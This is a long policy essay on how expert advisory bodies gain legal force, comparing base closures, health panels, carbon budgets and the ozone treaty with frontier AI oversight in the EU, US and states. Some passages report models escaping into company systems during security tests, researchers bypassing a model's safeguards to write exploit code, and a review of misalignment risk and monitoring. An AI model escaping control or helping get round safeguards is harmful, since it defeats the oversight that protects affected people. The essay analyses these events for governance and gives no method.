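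The National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform, which President Obama set up in 2010 to reduce the federal deficit, could not issue an official report because too few of its members agreed. Twelve of its 18 members were sitting members of Congress. An official report required 14 votes, but only 11 members backed the plan of spending cuts and tax increases. In March 2012 the House rejected a budget modelled on the plan by 382 votes to 38.

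Tama blames the split partly on the sitting legislators, who faced the same party pressures on the commission as in Congress. Colorado's experience fits this, since its first panel included four legislators and its second included none. But Tama notes that nobody felt the deficit was a crisis, and that the plan would have affected most Americans' living standards. A unanimous commission might have failed too. Despite the split, 64 senators urged Obama to support similar measures, and his own 2011 proposals drew heavily on the plan.

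### Whether consensus makes scientists too cautious

Consensus can also weaken the findings that rules are based on. Researchers have studied this most closely in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its authors look for conclusions they can all support, and governments then approve the summary line by line. In 2007 the authors projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of polar ice, because published research gave them no agreed way to estimate it. They said so, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case.

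Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the search for agreement had led the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, which policymakers need to know about. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with later observations in *Climate change prediction* and found that scientists had underestimated several changes, including sea level rise. They attributed this tendency, which they called "erring on the side of least drama", largely to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. Those norms would make a scientist working alone cautious too, so a different voting rule might help less than critics of consensus expect.

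The record on temperature is better. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007 with observed temperatures. Ten were consistent with observations, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual causes of warming. Many of the projections came from individual models, so they are only a loose test of committees, but they count against the idea that climate science is cautious about everything.

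AI advisory bodies have no comparable record of forecasts to check. However, the EU expert group cut its section on long-term risks to a footnote, treating an extreme outcome much as the IPCC treated the ice sheets.

### Votes, dissents and ranges

An expert body that cannot reach consensus can vote instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019, *The Milbank Quarterly*) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA's final decision differed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases. Even a divided vote is useful to the FDA because the agency has to decide on each application, whereas a legislature can respond to a divided panel by doing nothing.

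Members can also publish dissents. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and published his own, harsher observations as an appendix to its report. He noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. His appendix left the commission's common recommendations unchanged.

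Dissent was less useful in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash. In January 2011 its six Democratic appointees endorsed the main report, and the four Republican appointees published two dissents. The split gave each party its own official account of the crisis, though it came too late to weaken the main financial reform, which Congress had passed six months earlier.

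A body that works by consensus can still report the range of expert opinion on scientific questions, including extreme possibilities. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 specialists and gave more weight to those who did better on test questions with known answers. They found that a rise of more than two metres by 2100 was within the 90% range if emissions stayed high. The IPCC, which kept its consensus process, drew on this work in its 2021 report and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

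An estimate can be given as a range, but a law has to set one threshold and one set of duties. The first Colorado panel in effect gave legislators a range by showing them where companies and consumer advocates disagreed. In the spring of 2025, Rodriguez tried to choose a position within that range. Few of the panel's participants backed his bill, and he withdrew it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

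## How does expert advice gain legal force in other fields?

While Colorado's second panel worked, a law was set to take effect if legislators did nothing. Most expert advice, by contrast, lapses if politicians ignore it. A legal trigger changes that default because legislators or treaty members decide in advance what must happen once the experts report.

### Base closures: a list that Congress takes or leaves

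American military bases bring jobs, so members of Congress defend the ones in their districts even when they agree that the country has too many. In 1977 Congress required notice and environmental studies for each closure, and for the next decade the Defense Department closed no major base. Congress then handed the choice to a commission, first in 1988 and later under the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service, an independent mediator was supposed to insulate closures from the politics that had complicated them. Under the 1990 act the process has four steps:

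1. The Secretary of Defense draws up a list of closures, using published criteria and a plan of the forces the country will need.
2. A commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, reviews the list. It can change an entry if the Secretary departed substantially from the plan or the criteria.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list. After a rejection the commission can revise it once.
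4. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. Otherwise the department must start the closures within two years and finish within six.

A joint resolution to reject the list needs the signature of the president, who has just approved it, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The armed services committees can't hold the resolution indefinitely, because members can take it away from them after a deadline (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

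In May 2005 the Pentagon proposed 190 base closures and realignments. The base-closure commission accepted 119 unchanged and 45 with amendments, significantly modified 13, and rejected 13, including the closure of the submarine base at New London, Connecticut. President Bush sent the list to Congress on 15 September, and five days later Representative Ray LaHood introduced a resolution to reject it. The House Armed Services Committee recommended against the resolution, and the House defeated it by 324 votes to 85. The list became binding in November.

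All five lists of base closures, from 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, took effect, and neither chamber of Congress passed a resolution to reject one. Each list hurt only a minority of districts, so members whose bases survived had little reason to reject it and start again.

Congress can still refuse to start the process. The Defense Department asked for another round of base closures in 2015 and did not get it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The 2005 round had cost about $35 billion, against an estimate of $21 billion, which weakened the case for another. Congress has also been reluctant to use the method for larger questions. In January 2010, 53 senators voted to give a deficit commission a guaranteed vote on its plan, seven short of the 60 needed. Obama then created the fiscal commission by executive order, without that guarantee.

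### Health panels: advice that insurers must follow

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts who grade screenings, medicines and counselling by how much good they do and how strong the evidence is. Its grades were only guidance to doctors until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most private health insurers to cover, free of charge, any service with a grade of A or B. Because the act refers to the panel's current recommendations, a new grade changes what insurers must cover without another vote in Congress.

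In June 2019, for example, the Task Force gave an A grade to PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Insurers get at least a year's notice, so most plans had to cover it from January 2021. No administration before Trump's second had delayed or vetoed a Task Force recommendation, according to The Hill. Congress had done so once. In 2009, the Task Force stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties, and Congress wrote into the act that insurers should disregard the change.

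The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) does similar work for vaccines, with an extra step. It votes on a recommendation, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt it. An adopted recommendation determines what private insurers must cover. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal court ruling, lists other laws that refer to the committee, including those on veterans' care and on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Since 1993, the committee itself has set the list of vaccines for Vaccines for Children, a programme that buys vaccines for poorer families.

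CDC directors usually adopted the committee's recommendations. Defend Public Health's *Amicus Brief* (2026) cites a well-known exception from September 2021, when Rochelle Walensky overruled the committee and recommended Covid boosters for health workers and others in risky jobs.

### Carbon budgets: a duty to answer

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions for successive five-year periods, setting each cap, or carbon budget, about twelve years ahead. The act also created the Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts, to recommend the level of each budget. Ministers must take the recommendation into account, and if they choose a different level they must publish their reasons. Parliament then votes on the budget. The committee reports on progress every year, and the government must reply by mid-October.

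In December 2020 the Climate Change Committee recommended limiting UK emissions to 965 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2033 to 2037, which meant cutting annual emissions by 78% from their 1990 level by 2035. Ministers accepted the figure in April 2021, and Parliament approved it in June.

Ministers set all of the first six budgets at the level the committee had recommended, although they left international shipping out of the fifth against its advice. This is a strong record given that the committee's advice is not binding, but ministers who accept a budget that starts twelve years later are mostly committing their successors to meet it.

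The committee has had less success with the policies needed to meet the budgets. In July 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the emission cuts required by 2030. Ministers must reply to its advice but can reject it. Campaigners won High Court cases in 2022 and 2024, when judges ruled that the government's climate plans breached the act, but those cases relied on ministers' separate duty to prepare policies that will meet the budgets. The committee's advice therefore gains legal force indirectly, by influencing the budgets that bind the government.

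Ministers can overrule the committee if they explain why, and Parliament can vote down a budget or repeal the act. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it.

### The ozone treaty: assessments that lead to a vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to review those limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Like the UN's scientific panel on AI, they describe options without prescribing policy.

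The difference is that, under Article 2, the parties can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers without ratification by national parliaments. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change, called an adjustment, binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it.

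Adjustments made the treaty much stricter. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. The panels' first reports, in 1989, showed that halving would not be enough and that industry could replace them in nearly all uses. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, with later deadlines for developing countries.

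The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, all by consensus. They have never used the two-thirds vote that the treaty allows. The option may still have helped them agree, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without it.

The experts cannot make the parties act on an assessment. A party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice. The shortcut applies only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new group requires an amendment, such as the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

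### What these triggers depend on

The four fields had advantages that frontier AI has only in part.

| Field | What the experts can count | How they judge the evidence | Who carries out the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base closures | Bases, costs and savings | Criteria published before each round | Defense Department |
| Health panels | Illness and death prevented | Published grades for benefit and certainty | Federal and state insurance regulators |
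| Carbon budgets | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | Emissions inventories and climate models | Ministers, whom campaigners can take to court |
| Ozone layer | Tonnes of each chemical | Atmospheric measurements and laboratory chemistry | National regulators, with a fund for poorer countries |
| Frontier AI | Computing operations used in training | No agreed method for the worst risks | The EU's AI Office and Californian officials; no equivalent in Britain |

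Measurement is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Officials can count the computing operations used in a training run, but that count measures the run's size and is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. By contrast, a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it.

Expert advice can gain legal force without settled science. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers were still working out what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The parties agreed to a modest cut in ozone-depleting chemicals and a procedure for tightening it, and researchers confirmed the cause within a few years. Base closures involved no scientific consensus. In both cases, the legal trigger needed only a narrow question and a way to check the answer.

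The ozone treaty also benefited from luck that may not recur. CFC makers could sell substitutes, and the largest, DuPont, decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs. A few companies dominate the AI market, as they did the CFC market, but AI developers have no safer product to sell in place of a more capable model.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

When expert advice has legal force, politicians have a reason to control who gives it. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). He named the first replacements two days later. In December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending routine hepatitis B vaccination for newborns whose mothers test negative, and to leave the choice to parents. The CDC adopted the change.

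Kennedy's department also changed vaccine recommendations without consulting the committee he had chosen. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

After medical associations sued, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the new schedule, the new committee's votes and 13 appointments on 16 March. Murphy reasoned that Congress had tied so many benefits to the committee's recommendations that the CDC could not change the schedule without at least considering them. He also found that the new committee probably violated the legal requirement of fair balance. The government's lawyer had argued that courts could not review even a recommendation that people catch measles. The ruling is provisional, and Murphy said it was a close question whether the plaintiffs faced the irreparable harm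 needed to justify early intervention.

The statutory link to coverage protected the old schedule, but it also stopped new advice. Judge Murphy had suspended 13 of 15 appointments, and the government complained in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that this left too few members for a quorum. The administration appealed only that part of the order. At the hearing in October, the chief judge of the appeals court doubted that Murphy had explained why he could block the appointees. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the committee had not met since the ruling.

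Meanwhile, new vaccines have been waiting for CDC recommendations. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September that regulators had approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. Walensky told a conference that officials could not act on an extra early dose for infants during the current measles outbreak, or on coverage under Vaccines for Children. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reported that a new charter in June had narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines, and that the department was taking nominations for members until 31 December.

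Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules, which many doctors follow, but no federal law makes insurers pay for what a medical society recommends. In 2025 the insurers' trade association voluntarily promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the earlier list until the end of 2026.

### Who controls the Task Force

The Supreme Court settled a similar question about the Preventive Services Task Force in the same month that Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee. Braidwood Management, a Texas company whose owner objected on religious grounds to paying for PrEP, argued that the task force's members hold a powerful public office because their recommendations bind insurers. The Constitution would then require the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them, which had never happened.

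At first the government replied that the members were not officers. On that view, Congress had made their advice binding, much as a regulation can adopt a private organisation's technical standard. The government dropped this argument on appeal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision*.

On 27 June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the panel's members are "inferior officers", whom the health secretary can properly appoint, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court’s Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025) explains. The majority relied on the secretary's power to remove members at will and to block a recommendation during the year or more before it binds insurers, according to the summary of the Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc*.

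The ruling preserved free preventive care for people with private insurance but left the panel less independent. Congress had told the Task Force to be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. The majority read this as protecting members' judgement while they serve, but not their jobs. If the panel had been fully independent, its members would have needed Senate confirmation and its past recommendations would have been open to challenge. American law therefore requires more political control over a panel when its advice has more legal force.

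Kennedy soon used that control to cancel a series of Task Force meetings, and in May 2026 he dismissed two of its leaders, whose terms ran to 2027 and 2028. The dismissal letters said the decision was administrative and unrelated to performance, and invited both to reapply, according to Axios' *Kennedy fires heads of task force that sets insurance coverage rules* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reported that in July the department was preparing to name eight new members, half the panel, and planned a meeting in late August, the first in 17 months.

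The other three triggers expose their experts to less political pressure. Each base-closure commission dissolved after its round, and the 1990 act required the Senate to confirm members of the later ones. The British, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments jointly appoint the Climate Change Committee, so no single minister can replace it. The ozone panels answer to all the treaty's parties, and governments make the binding decisions.

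Politicians who dislike giving expert advice automatic legal force can also decline to appoint the experts. The Affordable Care Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, whose plans for limiting the cost of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, would have taken effect unless Congress passed an alternative. Some members of both parties strongly opposed the board. Medicare costs never rose fast enough to require a plan, no president nominated anyone to the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

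## What does the record imply for institutions responsible for frontier AI risk?

Most bodies that governments have set up to handle frontier AI risks cannot make a company do anything. The main exceptions are the European Commission's AI Office, a few state officials in the United States and, since June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which used export law to force two models off the market.

### Who can compel what

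| Body | Main work | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and researches their risks | Nothing; developers give access by agreement |
| US testing centre in the Commerce Department | Tests models before release | Nothing; developers give access by agreement |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Writes guides to testing AI systems | Nothing |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Tests systems and looks for gaps in the law | Nothing; the planned regulator needs legislation |
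| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Documents, access to models, safety measures and withdrawal from the EU market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Receive reports; the Attorney General can sue | Published frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
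| New York, from January 2027 | Registers large developers | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Oversees large developers | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 |

Britain founded the first AI safety institute after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts seven more founded in the next two years. Governments wanted tests that were independent of the companies' own, but an institute can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

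Governments can also change an institute's task at will. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Rachovitsa, both now concentrate on security risks, and American officials told scientists working with CAISI to drop "AI safety" from the skills they expected of members.

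CAISI's role shrank further in 2026. An executive order of 2 June divided the testing of new models among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, and days later officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

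Japan relies mainly on guidelines, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had reported on their safety practices under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima framework.

American states can demand more. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also submit summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. The state's Office of Emergency Services can read these documents and pass them on, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model or stop its use.

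New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three state laws could lose force if Congress adopts a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would require audits nationally but override state laws on AI development.

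The EU's AI Office has the broadest standing powers and few people to use them. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand access to frontier models, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has hired outside specialists to help officials spot signs that a model is escaping human control, according to The Irish Times (2026). One is METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

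### A code that experts wrote after the law

Legislators left the details of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models to a code of practice. In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They ran four working groups, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, and published three drafts. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, a little over two months late.

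Signing the code is voluntary. Until technical standards are ready, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did, still have the same duties and must show compliance some other way. The Commission may also give the code general validity across the EU.

The code therefore has more legal weight than ordinary soft law. One of its commitments requires companies with the most powerful models to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment as lawyers interpret a statute, from its wording, context and purpose.

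The order of events is the most useful part of this case. Experts usually advise first and then wait for a legislator to take up the idea. In Brussels, legislators had already voted for the duties, so the experts' text needed no further vote in Parliament. The duties began to apply 23 days after the code appeared. But the experts could only fill in the details of duties that politicians had already chosen.

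### How the scientific panel can raise an alert

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, separate from the Advisory Forum of companies and other interest groups. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular general-purpose model. The rules are in the Act and in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

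1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they may do on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's class of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
2. A simple majority of the members approves the alert, which takes 31 votes on a full panel. The alert must give a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons.
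3. The AI Office assesses the alert within two weeks. It may ask for more information, and the two weeks run only from the day the alert is complete.
4. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board and takes action.
5. If it acts, the Commission may demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and call on the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also place the model in the systemic-risk class, which brings extra duties.

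The Commission must consider the alert and decide whether to act. The AI Office has to state its reasons if it refuses the panel's request for information about a model, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert.

The panel also has limited means of gathering evidence. A third of its members, 20 on a full panel, can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. But a rapporteur appointed by officials must make the request, and the AI Office may refuse it.

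By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Act's scientific panel had issued an alert. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none. The panel could have issued one confidentially, since members send alerts through a secure channel. The page records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about AI that helps to build better AI. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

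The incidents were serious enough to justify an alert from the panel. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Google model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, and says Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar cases. By mid-October, Euronews was describing the incidents as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). But the Commission already knew about them and can use its powers without an alert, so the panel's silence is weak evidence that the procedure has failed.

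The better criticism is that the Commission appointed the panel too late. The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that it planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. Applications for the panel closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), so the panel could not send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

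### The US government withdraws two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

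The unpublished letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department had often sent is-informed letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one this broad.

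The order was binding but applied to only one company. Outside experts influenced it, but no advisory body is known to have recommended it. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

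Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made this point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

CAISI's researchers took part after the decision by testing the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. The new safeguard blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

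Critics objected to the method more than to the idea of intervening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had used no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic, arguing that a way around the safeguards was a reasonable concern because Anthropic itself had judged the version without them too dangerous for general release. Both points are fair, since the government may have had a good reason but nobody outside could check it.

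The order also affected companies that had received no such order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that a voluntary review backed by the threat of such an order amounts to licensing without a statute. The White House finalised its review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

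### Advice against the pace of AI

| Case | Starting point | Time until companies had duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's order | Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days, for one company |
| EU code of practice | Code, July 2025 | Under a month; nearly 13 months until full enforcement |
| California's working group | Report, June 2025 | 7 months |
| Colorado's second panel | Draft text, March 2026 | About 10 months, if the act starts on time |
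| EU expert group | Ethics guidelines, April 2019 | 70 months until the AI Act's first bans applied |
| UK AI Council | Roadmap, January 2021 | No general AI law after 71 months |

The table leaves out Japan's law, which has no penalties.

Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much AI can change in that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

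Those eight months are only slightly longer than the seven between the California report and the first duties on companies. One test cannot measure how dangerous a model is, and developers work hard to raise scores on well-known tests. Still, a panel's description of what models could do in March would have been badly out of date before its advice bound any company, even at California's pace.

Government programmes with fixed deadlines have the same problem. Congress told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028, but companies release new frontier models many times a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress also ordered a steering committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, but gave it no staff or budget of its own.

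Most of the delay comes after experts report, so legislators can't fix it just by asking them to write faster. They can create lasting powers first and let experts supply the changing details, as the EU did with its code. Several proposals would give experts or officials such powers in advance.

### A duty to answer advice

Governments could be required to reply publicly to expert advice within a fixed time, as British ministers must when they reject a recommended carbon budget. This is the easiest option to adopt, and it leaves decisions with elected politicians while making it harder for them to shelve a report quietly. The EU could apply this rule to qualified alerts by requiring the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with trade secrets removed.

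Officials who have a duty to reply to an advisory body may write empty replies. The duty also works only if the body's mandate lets it make specific proposals, which rules out the UN's scientific panel.

### Thresholds that start a review

Legislators could decide in advance which results require a government to examine a model. Companies would then know the test before release, and officials would have less room to single out a company they dislike. The Commerce Department had no published test of this kind in June.

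Governments already use computing power as a threshold, though it is a weak measure of danger. The American executive order instead directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark could support a mandatory system later.

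A classified benchmark makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions. One compromise would be to publish the review rules and each model's result while keeping the test questions secret.

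Companies are also writing thresholds. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a method gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale might have settled the argument about Fable 5, which was mostly about how much ability an attacker gained. But the companies that would have to meet the standard should not be the only ones deciding which scores count as dangerous.

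### Standing access for evaluators

Evaluators with a permanent right to see models and internal records would not depend on a company's goodwill. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk claims shows why that matters. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training.

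In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

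Access changed the evaluators' view, which is a strong argument for requiring it. The review also shows that access may resolve little uncertainty, because METR saw confidential material and could still offer only a best guess. A government would therefore be wrong to treat such a review as a safety certificate.

There are practical risks too. Few people can do this work, and the Commission is already hiring from the same small group. Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them, a problem Illinois will have to deal with before its audits begin in 2028. Permanent access also gives more people the chance to leak or steal a dangerous model.

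### Review powers and a waiting period

Soares reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

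The waiting period covers internal use of new models, which most current rules barely address. Under SB 53, a company normally reports on the risks of internal use every three months, so a new model could help build its successor before the state reads anything about it. The length of the waiting period also seems reasonable, given that Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve one narrow problem with Fable 5, and METR's review appeared about three months after the date of the claim it examined.

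A wait achieves little unless somebody uses it to test the model. The table above shows that no government could create a new reviewer in 90 days, so the reviewer and its powers would have to exist beforehand. Officials would also need to define "much stronger", and a developer could stay under that threshold by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Companies in countries without the rule would not have to wait.

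David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller rivals out. But the waiting period would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the plan favoured incumbents would depend on where a statute set its thresholds and who advised on them.

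The power to block training carries the largest risk, because a government could use it against companies it dislikes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. The case for voluntary testing weakened when officials stopped CAISI from publishing its results.

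### The case for keeping experts advisory

Some people would go further and let experts decide whether a company may release a model. One serious objection is that experts do not answer to voters. But leaving the decision to an elected administration does not guarantee accountability either, since voters could not read the June order or the reasons for it.

The science is also uncertain. In June the experts disagreed about whether the Amazon researchers had found anything unusual, and METR would not vouch for the methods behind a claim it thought was probably true. A panel with a binding vote would have to answer yes or no despite such disagreements. Politicians face the same uncertainty, however, so it is as much a reason to make decisions cautious and reversible as to keep experts from making them.

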